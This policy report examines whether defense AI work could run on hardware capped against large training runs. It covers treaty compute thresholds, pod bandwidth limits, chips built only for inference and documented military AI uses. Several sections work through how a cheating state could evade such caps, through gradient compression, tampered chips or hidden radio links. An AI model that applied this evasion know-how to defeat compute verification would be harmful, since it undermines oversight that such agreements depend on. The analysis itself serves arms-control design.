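# Whether military and intelligence AI missions could run on capability-capped hardware

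## What would it mean to exempt defense computing but cap its hardware?

Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit the size of the AI models anyone may train. To enforce such a limit, states would have to know what each other's large collections of AI chips are doing, and some of those chips belong to armed forces and intelligence agencies, which keep their work secret. An agreement could leave defense computers uninspected as long as they consist of *capability-capped hardware*, meaning chips or clusters with physical limits that let them run AI models but not efficiently train the largest ones. No treaty currently limits the size of AI training runs, with or without such an exemption. The idea combines parts of several proposals, and whether it could work depends first on some arithmetic.

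### Training a model and running it

A large AI model consists mostly of *parameters*, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The biggest models have hundreds of billions or more. A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. During *training*, a computer feeds the model huge amounts of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that come next, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. *Inference* means running the finished model to produce output, without changing its parameters. *Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data to fit it to a task. For example, an intelligence agency might fine-tune a general model on its own past reports. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts it according to how they score.

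Engineers count this work in FLOP, or floating-point operations, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. Two rules of thumb are standard in the field:

- Training takes about 6 × active parameters × training tokens.
- Inference takes about 2 × active parameters for each token.

Only active parameters count because many models send each token through just part of the network. Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives the 2. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error and takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, bringing the total to 6.

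By these rules, training a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A 1,000-token answer would take 2 × 10^14 FLOP, or thirty billion times less, and the model would have to process 30 trillion tokens before running it had used as much compute as training it. A large defense establishment might eventually process that many, but it would do so through a great many separate requests, each of which needs only a few chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the minimum for running some of the best models of that year at around ten chips. Developers typically spread a training run over thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, and a hardware cap would exploit that difference.

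### Why the proposals count operations

The most detailed draft agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do than how much computation goes into them, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use computation as a proxy.

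Computation also has the advantage of requiring hardware that an inspector can count. Frontier-scale training (training a general model with about as much computation as the largest current runs) takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips that very few companies can make. Harack, Trager and colleagues likewise argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can place checkable controls on chips more easily than on data or algorithms because chips are physical.

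The table shows the MIRI draft's three thresholds and how long two sizes of cluster would take to reach each one. Scher and colleagues measure clusters in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip, and assume that the chips run at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format. The times in the middle row are calculated from their figures.

| Training computation | Rule in the draft | 16 H100-equivalents | 10,000 H100-equivalents |
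|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Report in advance, get approval, accept monitoring | 7.3 days | about 17 minutes |
| Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of finished models | about 73 days | under 3 hours |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | 2 years | 1.2 days |

These limits are strict. The upper one was slightly below the computation used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 existing models that had already exceeded it. The hypothetical model above would use six times the limit. States could keep using models that predate the agreement but could not train them much further.

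The 16 chips in the table are the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, or above the 1,280 gigabytes of memory on 16 H100s, would have to be in a declared data center open to inspection. Chips in separate buildings would still count as one cluster if they were linked at more than 25 gigabits per second or worked on the same job. The rule would affect few private individuals, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, but it would affect a military, because a single large modern AI server can exceed the limit. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same thresholds, including the 16-chip limit.

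Computation is an imperfect measure of capability, as its proponents acknowledge. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year, which would amount to a factor of about 240 over five years. They therefore also propose restricting AI research and letting the agreement's technical agency revise the thresholds. Algorithmic progress is a particular problem for capped hardware, because rebuilding machines is harder than lowering a treaty threshold.

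### What the MIRI draft does about military computing

The draft does not exempt military computing. The technical agency could permit larger training runs for activities it judges safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but the draft does not list defense among its examples. Large military clusters would fall under the general rule, which requires continuous on-site verification of how the chips are used. This could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements, declarations of every workload and re-running declared workloads to check the declarations. If the agency could not get enough assurance about some chips, their owner would have to switch them off.

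For any training run above 10^22 FLOP, a state would also have to give the agency's staff supervised access to all of the training data, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. Scher and colleagues list classified data among the things that access logs and other safeguards should protect, so they evidently expect the staff to see some of it. By the same rule of thumb as before, the reporting duty for the invented 100-billion-parameter model would begin at roughly 17 billion tokens of fine-tuning data.

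Two paragraphs of the draft's article on chip use soften this. One would let the agency adapt its methods to how sensitive a site is for national security, so a secret facility might have more automated checks and fewer visits from foreigners. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues write that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but that the parties would still have to verify that these organizations' data centers were not doing dangerous AI work. They also worry that unequal treatment could look unfair and weaken the agreement. The other paragraph would let the agency restrict hardware, for instance by slowing the links between chips, so that permitted inference is easy to tell from prohibited training. The draft does not offer secret sites lighter inspection in exchange for accepting these hardware limits.

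### The secrecy problem

If an intelligence agency used a language model to translate intercepted telephone calls, anyone who saw the inputs would learn which telephones the agency listens to, and the agency would soon lose the source. The images that a model sorts for an air force can show which sites the air force is thinking of attacking, and a planning staff's questions about fuel and bridges can reveal where a brigade is about to move. An inspector who wants proof that a machine is only doing inference may have to look at this information, even though it has nothing to do with training a large model.

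Re-running workloads shows how hard this is to avoid. In the method Scher and Thiergart describe, a data center's operator keeps a register of jobs, and a verifier repeats a sample of them in a second data center that both sides trust. In principle the second data center could report only whether the declaration was true. But it would still need the code, and both governments would have to believe that it leaked nothing, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. They expect that in some futures a government would guard its models' code and parameters as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

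Harack and colleagues use the term "transparency-security tradeoff" for the general problem that the openness that would demonstrate compliance is also believed to make a state less secure. The problem is much older than AI. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, overflights, seismographs and intelligence-gathering. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did allow on-site inspection, but with limits. Inspectors at former missile plants could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile, but could not go inside the plants or the trucks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites a similar precedent for data centers, a treaty that allowed a limited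 number of highly structured inspections to count and check specific hardware.

Better verification technology might make an exemption for defense computing unnecessary. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to govern even that work. They conclude that a few years of serious effort could produce verification devices and a jointly verified data center that could check computations without exposing them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are also hopeful about the long run, but they judge that states could probably circumvent the chip-based and sensor-based methods until research makes substantial progress. An exemption therefore looks most useful before such tools exist, or for agencies that would never trust them.

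For now, the most common advice is to keep AI data centers out of sensitive military facilities. Scher and Thiergart recommend this because inspectors who came to look at the chips might learn something about the rest of the base, and they think states could arrange the separation within one or two years. Harack and colleagues list much the same advice among their best practices. It is sensible for some systems, such as payroll software and perhaps maintenance models, which a defense ministry could run in an ordinary building elsewhere. But moving the data center protects only the secrets of the base. Intercepted calls would be just as secret at the new site, and a warship's onboard computers have to stay on the ship. Scher and Thiergart themselves observe that physical inspection of data centers that run classified government networks may be politically difficult, and they count the monitoring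 of military data centers as a possible security risk.

### The bargain

The alternative is for inspectors to check only what the machines are capable of doing. Military and intelligence hardware that met the agreed physical limits would become *exempted defense compute*, and nobody from outside would ask what ran on it. Scher and Thiergart supply much of the reasoning, although they do not propose the exemption. Their method for verifying a training limit begins by excluding computers that are incapable of a large training run. To make a cluster incapable of such a run, they favor limiting the *interconnect*, the links that carry data between chips, partly because an inspector can confirm such a limit without seeing the algorithms, parameters or data.

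Inspectors would still have to count the chips, examine the cables, and either return or leave cameras behind to make sure no one had changed them. An agency would have to open its machine room to inspection so that it could keep its work private.

Other states would also lose the ability to see whether an exempted site was fine-tuning a model beyond the permitted amount or using finished models to do forbidden AI research. The hardware would protect them against excess fine-tuning only to the extent that it slowed the process. Scher and colleagues considered the forbidden research a modest danger in August 2025, when existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance the creation of superintelligence merely by running. That judgment is weaker now that AI systems do a growing share of the research at the leading labs, so a promise that a machine can only run models is less reassuring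 than it was.

The cap also cannot simply be a small number of chips. Sixteen H100s would be safe by the draft's standards but would not serve a whole defense ministry. Ten thousand might, but without other restrictions they could reach the draft's upper threshold in little more than a day. Any workable limit has to let a large cluster answer many separate requests quickly while making it slow at training one model.

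Whether the missions would still work on capped hardware depends on engineering and on what armed forces actually use AI for. Whether states would agree to the cap is a separate, political question. Even if all its missions would still work, a government might refuse because it did not want foreign cameras in a classified building or wanted to keep the option of training its own models later. It might also accept a cap that ruled out a few missions, if its rivals had to bear the same loss.

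## How can hardware be limited so that it runs large models but cannot train them?

The most developed proposal is to slow the links between groups of chips. Other proposals are to build a limit into the chips, for example by fixing which chips can communicate or leaving out functions needed for training.

### Why training needs fast links

To train a large model on thousands of chips, developers usually divide the chips into groups, each with a full copy of the model. At every step, each group processes its own share of the text and calculates a *gradient*, a list with one number for each parameter, giving the correction it needs. The groups then average their gradients before the next step so that the copies stay identical. Engineers call this *data parallelism*. Because the gradient is as large as the model itself, each group must send and receive that much data at every step, and a training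 run can have hundreds of thousands of steps.

Inference needs no such exchange, because the parameters never change. One group of chips can translate a telephone call while another summarizes a report, without exchanging any data. Only text goes in and out, and it takes few bits to send, because a computer can send each token as its position in the model's vocabulary. Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta released for anyone to download in 2024, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough for each one.

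Running and training a large model both require fast links within a group of chips. A large model does not fit on one chip, so several chips each hold a part of it and exchange intermediate results for every token. Limiting all links would therefore severely slow inference as well as training. The proposals instead let chips communicate quickly within a small group, or *pod*, and restrict only the traffic entering or leaving it.

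### The pod proposal

Scher and Thiergart develop the idea in an appendix. Each pod would have about 128 chips, connected to each other at 400 gigabits per second or more. The pod's link to everything outside would carry 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second in each direction, 400,000 times slower. They aim to make a large training run take about 100 times as long as it would on the same chips with fast links, but do not claim to make it impossible. They chose 128 chips because Meta used groups of that size for most of Llama's training, and because models run more efficiently on larger pods than on the minimum of about ten chips.

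An operator could apply the limit to chips it already owns by using network equipment with a physical switch for high or low speed. Inspectors would check the switch during visits, and cameras would monitor it between them. Inspectors would also have to look for other connections. A hidden radio as fast as a 5G phone, around 500 megabits per second, might be enough for a pod to join a training run. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

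The limit also slows the loading of models onto the chips. At 1 megabit per second, loading Llama would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose allowing high speed at intervals, perhaps once every 48 hours, and leave the details to later work. A single 400-gigabit link could load 2 terabytes in 40 seconds, but an opening of that length would also let a pod send out a full gradient. However, a pod that exchanged gradients only every 48 hours would have to work alone for nearly 28,000 steps between exchanges at the pace of Llama's training. In the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite, groups worked alone for at most 500 steps. An agreement could also allow high speed only for incoming data, which is all that loading requires.

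A state can quickly switch this limit off. Scher and Thiergart cite the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement as an example of how a change in domestic politics can end such an arrangement. A government that expelled the inspectors could soon turn its pods back into one large cluster. Other states would know, but they would have little time to respond.

A pod is also a small training cluster. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions, a pod of 128 H100s would take about three months to reach the draft's upper threshold of 10^24 FLOP, and 25 years to complete a run 100 times larger. Limiting pods to this size could therefore make the largest training runs impractically slow, but an agreement with thresholds as low as the draft's would need smaller pods or some further restriction.

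### A worked example

Suppose a state wants to train a model with one trillion parameters on many pods, and each number in the gradient takes up 2 bytes, so the gradient is 2 terabytes (TB). These figures and the ones in the table below are illustrative assumptions and calculations, not published results. In a standard exchange, each pod sends 2 TB and receives 2 TB, so 4 TB must cross its link at every step. A link that carries 100 megabytes per second (MB/s) in total would need 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours, while an entire step of Llama's training took about 6 seconds.

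Llama's developers processed about 16 million tokens per step. At that rate, training on 10 trillion tokens would take 625,000 steps, and the exchanges alone would last almost 800 years. If one of these pods instead ran a finished model and wrote 20,000 tokens per second, at 4 bytes each, its output would need 80 kilobytes per second, less than a thousandth of what the same link can carry.

Developers can reduce how much chips communicate during training, so a 100 MB/s limit is less safe than it looks from these numbers. In some experiments, groups of chips trained separately for 100 steps or more before averaging their results. In others, researchers compressed gradients more than a hundredfold. Scher and Thiergart assume that a cheating state could combine the two methods and cut communication by a factor of 10,000. They call this a rough estimate, partly because the compression result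 comes from fine-tuning rather than training a model from scratch.

| Total speed of the link out of each pod | Time for a full exchange of 4 TB | Average time per step after a 10,000-fold saving | Share of the link that the text output needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s | 67 minutes | 0.4 seconds | 0.008% |
| 100 MB/s | 11 hours | 4 seconds | 0.08% |
| 125 KB/s (1 megabit per second) | about a year | 53 minutes | 64% |

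A link that could carry the stated amount in both directions at once would halve these times. Only the slowest link would then still delay a determined state for decades, and a delay of 4 seconds per step is hardly an obstacle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) traces the limit in the first row to a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls. That older proposal would have kept traffic outside a pod below 1 GB/s, which on these assumptions would barely slow a state that used the newer methods.

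Scher and Thiergart arrive at a limit of 1 megabit per second in a similar way, using Llama's published figures. Llama's gradient is about 812 gigabytes, and a pod would have to send and receive that much every 6.2 seconds during training, which takes 131 GB/s in each direction. During inference, the same pod would need at most about 85 KB/s for the text it reads, and less for the text it writes. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. The 10,000-fold saving reduces the training requirement to 13.1 MB/s. Slowing that training by a factor of 100 requires a limit of about 131 KB/s, which they round to 125 KB/s, or 1 megabit per second.

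This leaves a much narrower gap than the first comparison suggests. After the saving, training needs only about 150 times as much bandwidth as text, so a limit that slows training a hundredfold leaves only about 1.5 times the bandwidth that text needs. Compressing the text too would widen the gap, and better training methods would narrow it. Scher and Thiergart also had to extrapolate inference speed from a test with 16 chips, which they name as a major source of error. A newer pod that produced text ten times as fast as the one in the example would need 800 KB/s without compression, far more than the limit allows. Scher and Thiergart present the figure as an illustration, and an actual agreement would need measurements on current hardware.

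A state might also try to split a model by layers, with the first layers in one pod and the next in another. The pods would then pass on intermediate results for each token instead of exchanging whole gradients. This takes far less bandwidth than data parallelism but still much more than sending text. For a hypothetical chain of 128 pods, Scher and Thiergart assume a model unusually well suited to this approach, with only 5,000 numbers in each intermediate result. A link of 1 megabit per second would carry 12.5 tokens per second. With hundredfold compression it would carry 1,250, and training would still be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's was.

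### Inference that needs more bandwidth than text

Video is the most obvious problem for armed forces. A compressed high-definition stream takes roughly 5 megabits per second, so under the 1-megabit limit a pod of 128 chips could not receive even one drone's video. A 100-megabyte satellite image would take more than 13 minutes to arrive. A limit of 100 MB/s would let the pod receive about 160 video streams, but the table shows that this limit does little to hinder training.

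Scher and Thiergart say they are unsure how a limit on the data entering and leaving a pod could accommodate models that handle images or video. They suggest keeping most pods to text and putting the pods that handle images or video under additional oversight, which would partly defeat the purpose of an exemption. They also suggest compressing the data before it enters the pod, or restricting only the data that leaves. Restricting only outgoing data looks the most promising for defense, because a model that analyzes drone video or searches satellite images takes in a lot of data but can report its findings in a few sentences. A fast incoming link would not be enough to bring a pod into a training run, since the pod would also have to send out its gradients. Models that generate images or video would still run into the limit.

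An agency with capped hardware would have to read long documents and write the answers in the same pod. Some operators use one group of chips for reading and another for writing, which means moving the intermediate results that the model stores for every token so that it can refer back to them. In a model with Llama's design, these results can take up around 500 kilobytes per token, or 50 gigabytes for a document of 100,000 tokens. Moving them over a link of 1 megabit per second would take more than four days. The text itself, at 4 bytes per token, takes up only 400 kilobytes and would enter the pod in about three seconds.

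The model must also fit into the pod. A pod of 128 H100s has about 10 TB of memory, more than enough for the trillion-parameter model. If an operator split a larger model across two pods, the intermediate results for each token would have to cross the slow link between them. In Llama these are 16,384 numbers of 2 bytes each, so a link of 1 megabit per second would carry fewer than four tokens per second across all users. Scher and Thiergart count this effect as a possible use of the limit, because an agreement could require pods small enough to keep states from running very large models.

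Many chips also do work unrelated to AI models. Ansari found no published analysis of how to set a bandwidth limit that would stop frontier-scale training but permit other high-performance computing. Simulations that run across many linked chips, such as weather forecasts, could need fast links for much the same reason as training, so a defense ministry might have to run them on machines outside the exemption.

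### Limits built into the chips

The table compares slow network links with the alternatives. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated technical feasibility and estimated development time. Ansari's scale, from April 2026, runs from "currently deployable" through "near-term" (requires engineering but no fundamental research) and "requires R&D" to "speculative" (no clear path to building it).

| Limit | What it slows | Scher and Thiergart | Ansari |
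|---|---|---|---|
| Slow network links between pods | Training across pods | High, 1–2 years | Near-term |
| Chips manufactured in a fixed set | Training across sets | Medium, 3–5 years | Speculative |
| Adjustable cap on linked chips | Training on more chips than the cap allows | Medium, 2–5 years (for similar limits in firmware) | Speculative |
| Ceiling on each chip's speed or memory bandwidth | Both training and inference | No rating; US export rules already use such ceilings | No rating |
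| Chips built only for inference | Training on those chips | Medium, 1–4 years | No rating |

In a *fixed set*, the manufacturer would assemble the chips into a pod and set each one to communicate at high speed only with the others. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that test themselves for altered firmware or extra connections and stop working if they find any. A state could not switch this limit off, but the scheme would require new hardware and make repairs awkward. Chips in large clusters fail fairly often, and O'Gara and colleagues do not know whether an owner could replace a broken one without gaining a way to add others.

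An *adjustable cap* on connections between chips would be more flexible. Every chip would have a cryptographic identity, check the identity of any chip that tried to connect, and refuse connections beyond an agreed number. Only a trusted authority could change that number, and it could lower the cap without replacing any machines as better algorithms made smaller clusters more dangerous. A military would have to accept an outside body having this control over its computers. One way to enforce the cap is to encrypt everything that leaves a chip and control who receives the keys. Nvidia's H100 already has encryption hardware for its connection to the server's main processor, but probably not what it would need for its fast links to other chips.

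O'Gara and colleagues point out a weakness of both designs. A cheater might need to tamper with only a few chips, then use them to carry averaged gradients between clusters that are supposed to be separate. Data could also travel between chips through the servers' main processors, though more slowly.

The likely cheat here is a government that has its own laboratories and possesses the chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by the Washington think tank CNAS, found that manufacturers do not usually design commercial chip security to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It estimated that leading firms could close this gap in 18 months to four years, and Ansari cites an estimate of another four years before enough of the new chips would be in use. CNAS suggests that chips that reveal tampering without preventing it might be enough where someone occasionally inspects them.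 The MIRI draft similarly relies on inspectors' physical access until its members have developed tamper-resistant mechanisms.

### Slower chips

An agreement could also cap each chip's speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) already uses such limits in export licensing. Since January 2026, the bureau has considered exports of AI chips to China case by case if the chips stay below 21,000 on a scale of processing performance and below 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth. An independent American laboratory must test samples before each shipment. This shows that outsiders can check a chip's specifications without knowing what it will run.

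A speed ceiling does little to separate training from inference, however. A state can make up for slow chips by linking more of them, and Nvidia's H200, which falls below both American ceilings, is a good chip for training. A ceiling on memory bandwidth would even harm inference most. To write one token, a chip reads each active parameter from memory, usually as 2 bytes, and performs about two operations with it, or one operation per byte. The two American ceilings imply that a chip exactly at both limits could perform about 200 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte. Unless it served many requests at once, it would spend most of its time waiting for memory. In training, a chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters, so the speed of its arithmetic matters more.

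Capping arithmetic speed is therefore the better of the two options, but it would also slow prompt processing, which depends mainly on arithmetic. An intelligence agency would notice the delay when it fed long intercepts into a model and asked for short summaries.

Export controls also show that manufacturers can design around a limit on individual chips. The earlier American rules limited the speed of links between chips, and Nvidia designed chips for China that stayed under the limit. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the bureau dropped that criterion in October 2023 and used total performance and performance density instead. A limit on a whole pod would be harder to design around than a limit on one chip, because inspectors could measure everything that crosses the pod's boundary.

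Some proposals would count a chip's operations without slowing them. The H100 already has counters for this, though Ansari considers them weak protection against a cheating owner because software can access them. In one scheme, a chip would drop to 1 percent of its performance when its license ran out. But a count of total operations does not distinguish training from inference, so a busy translation service would use up its allowance just as a training run would.

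### Chips built only for inference

In principle, the simplest solution would be a chip that cannot train models at all. Companies already sell chips specialized for inference, such as Amazon's Inferentia and those made by Groq, but these may still be able to train. Scher and Thiergart mention a blog post that describes training on Inferentia. MIRI's *Summary* of their work, published in 2026, says that chips like Groq's would probably be inefficient at training a model from scratch, if they worked for it at all, but that a determined state might use them anyway. A chip for this purpose would have to be deliberately designed to prevent training.

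Hardware that runs large models but cannot train them is difficult to design because training and inference use the same basic arithmetic. An engineer could fix the order of a chip's operations so that it only runs forward through a model, but a state might put great effort into getting around that. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of blocking the backward pass in software as low, with 2 to 15 years of development, and say that it may be impossible. They rate the feasibility of chips that accept only code approved by an international authority as medium, with 2 to 5 years of development. The approved code might, for example, run one particular model on one type of server. An intelligence agency would then have to tell the authority which models it used, and perhaps show it the code.

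A chip that could not train at all could not fine-tune either. Agencies that wanted to adapt a model to their own files would need other machines, whereas a pod with slow outside links could still fine-tune the model internally.

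## What do armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for, and on what machines?

Almost every publicly known military use of AI consists of running a finished model or training a small one. The best evidence comes from the United States, where officials often announce user numbers, and from Ukraine, where drone makers describe their products to investors and journalists. Much less is known publicly about China, whose participation in an agreement would matter just as much.

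Published accounts rarely describe the machines, so the last two columns of this table rest partly on what each kind of task normally requires.

| Mission | Example | Kind of computing | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | GenAI.mil, a Pentagon portal to commercial chatbots | Inference with large language models | Data centers |
| Intelligence analysis | Ukrainian software that reads intercepted Russian messages | Inference with language and audio models | Data centers |
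| Targeting and planning | Maven Smart System in the 2026 Iran campaign | Image recognition, inference with a large language model | Data centers and command posts |
| Logistics | Daily summaries of aircraft and cargo movements | Inference with language models, ordinary databases | Data centers |
| Cyber defense | Searching software for flaws | Long inference jobs with large models, small models that watch network traffic | Data centers and the defended networks |
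| Simulation | Practice dogfights for an AI pilot | Reinforcement learning of small models, physics calculations | Data centers and supercomputers |
| Autonomy on weapons | Drones that steer themselves to the target | Inference with small vision models | On the drone |

The rough calculations below illustrate how much computing some of these tasks need, and are not published figures. They are based on a language model with 100 billion active parameters and an H100 that achieves 10^14 FLOP per second. That speed is a tenth of what Scher and colleagues assume for training, because real workloads often use chips inefficiently.

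### Office work

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). About 500,000 of them used generative AI almost every day. The department had roughly 80,000 users of such tools when the second Trump administration began.

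*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a higher number that another official gave the same week. Both figures cannot be right if they count the same thing, since a single week cannot have more users than the whole period. The Pentagon had already announced 1.7 million at the end of August, so Mazol's number may have been out of date. Even the lower figure is more than half the workforce.

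The vast majority of military work is unclassified, and much of it consists of routine documents in personnel, logistics and contracting, according to a person familiar with the military's use of OpenAI's products cited in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil are allowed to handle sensitive information but not classified information. Although the Pentagon would not want foreign inspectors reading its contracts, an agreement would therefore not need a special exemption to protect military secrets in this work. That will change if the department carries out the plan Mazol described, which is to extend the most advanced commercial models to its secret and top-secret networks and to special access programs, which have even tighter secrecy rules.

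The Pentagon is preparing a trial in which AI would help decide how secret a document is, and it has a backlog of about 140 million pages on paper (Lawrence 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). At 500 tokens a page, reading the whole backlog once would take 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which a pod of 128 H100s could do in about 13 days. Sending the uncompressed text to the pod would take about 26 days if its link to the outside carried only 1 megabit per second, the limit that Scher and Thiergart propose. Scanning the paper would probably take longer than either the reading or the transfer.

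### Intelligence, targeting and planning

The Maven Smart System is software from the American company Palantir that combines satellite images, radar, flight paths, ship positions and classified intelligence on one screen, and uses image recognition to find and track possible targets (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps widened its access from October 1 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The Pentagon now also uses Maven for logistics, readiness and budgeting, so some of the new users never choose a target (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

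The best-known case is Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts the pace at more than twice that of the opening of the 2003 Iraq war. Stanley credits Maven with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. These figures measure speed, not how many of the targets were correct or how much of the work Claude did compared with the image recognition and the officers.

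Producing such a list could take little computing. If a model read 100,000 tokens of reports for each of 1,000 targets, it would need about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Three H100s could do that in a day, although a large model would need around ten to fit into memory. A real staff would ask many more questions and reject many candidates, but even a hundred times as much reading would occupy about 230 chips for a day. The chips would not need to exchange gradients for any of this work.

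Image recognition takes even less arithmetic, but it needs much more data. The smallest version of YOLOv8, a popular open-source program for finding objects in pictures, performs about 9 billion operations on a 640-by-640-pixel image. A satellite image of 100 million pixels contains about 244 such squares, which an H100 could search in roughly 20 milliseconds. The chip would sit idle for more than 13 minutes while a 1-megabit-per-second link delivered the next 100-megabyte image. An agency that searches satellite images would therefore care much more about the speed of the incoming link than about a ban on large training runs.

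Ukraine also uses AI to analyze sound and text. Zvook detects threats by sound, and Griselda extracts intelligence from the text of group chats and intercepted Russian communications. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that AI replaces 99 percent of human labor in this kind of analysis. The exact figure deserves some caution because CSIS relied on interviews with officials and manufacturers, some of whom had products to sell. The work suits capped hardware well, since text takes up little data and each intercepted message can be analyzed separately.

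### Logistics

US Transportation Command moves troops and cargo around the world. During the Iran campaign it put data scientists in its operations center, next to the officers running the movements, and told them to deliver a first version of each tool within 24 hours. They made about 33 apps in the first two weeks.

One tool read incoming State Department cables and summarized those that affected transport, for example because a country had restricted flights over its territory. Another gave the commander a summary each morning of movements and delays in the last 24 hours. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, told Vincent that the tool produced this summary in about 15 seconds, a job that had previously taken four or five people hours.

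A team with 24 hours to deliver a prototype is connecting existing models to the command's data, not training a large model, and most of the value comes from having that data in one place. Stanley likewise says the Pentagon is good at tactical uses but not at linking its supply records, all the way back to manufacturers, to prepare for a fight of 90 or 180 days. Better databases would help with that more than a larger training run. Planning which aircraft should carry which load is an old mathematical problem that ordinary processors can handle without a language model.

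### Cyber defense and simulation

Network defenders can use AI to check code for mistakes, write repairs and look for intruders. In a competition that ended in 2025, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA had teams build systems that used language models to find and repair flaws in open-source software. Reading a program of 10 million lines once, at about 10 tokens per line, takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the same as the 1,000 targets above. Real systems read the code repeatedly, run it and test their own repairs, so the total can be much higher. But many groups of chips can examine different parts of the code without exchanging much data.

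Another reason capped hardware may suit cyber defense less well is that a defender wants a model at least as good at finding flaws as the attacker's. This raises the question of [which missions could require a state to train a frontier model itself]. Watching live network traffic, by contrast, involves huge amounts of incoming data but mostly small models, which can run on the network's own equipment.

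Simulations differ greatly in the hardware they need. Physics simulations of weapons, aircraft or weather need fast links among many processors, so a defense ministry would probably keep them on separate machines.

The other kind is practice for AI systems. In 2020 DARPA staged simulated dogfights in which a program trained by reinforcement learning beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. Such a program needs a lot of practice, but its model can be tiny compared with language models. By the usual rule for training, a model with a million parameters that learned from 10 billion moments of simulated flight would take 6 × 10^16 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. Running the simulator might take more compute than updating the model. War games in which language models play the commanders mainly use inference.

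### The shortage of computing

Pentagon officials worry about having too few chips for all this. Stanley said in September 2026 that companies were putting AI into everything and that this scared him. "Capacity for compute is going to be difficult for us to overcome," he said, according to Harper. He proposed choosing models of the right size for each task to reduce the department's inference costs.

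Mazol told the same conference that computing was one of the department's biggest challenges, partly because it needs secure machines. He wants Congress to fund a program called AI Arsenal, which would include government-owned data centers run by contractors, more computing in important regions, and computing in containers near the front. But his example of the problem was that the department cannot use commercial data centers to train a model on classified data. So although Stanley worries more about inference, the department clearly intends to do some training of its own.

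The shortage both helps and hurts a treaty. A ministry that uses most of its chips to answer questions loses little if those chips are bad at large training runs. But it will also want many more of them, and a larger exempted stock would be more dangerous if the government ever removed the cap.

### AI on drones

The smallest military computers are the most numerous. Ukrainian soldiers fly cheap drones by watching video from an onboard camera, and both sides jam the radio signals that carry it. Even without jamming, a drone often loses contact as it descends toward its target, because hills or buildings block the signal.

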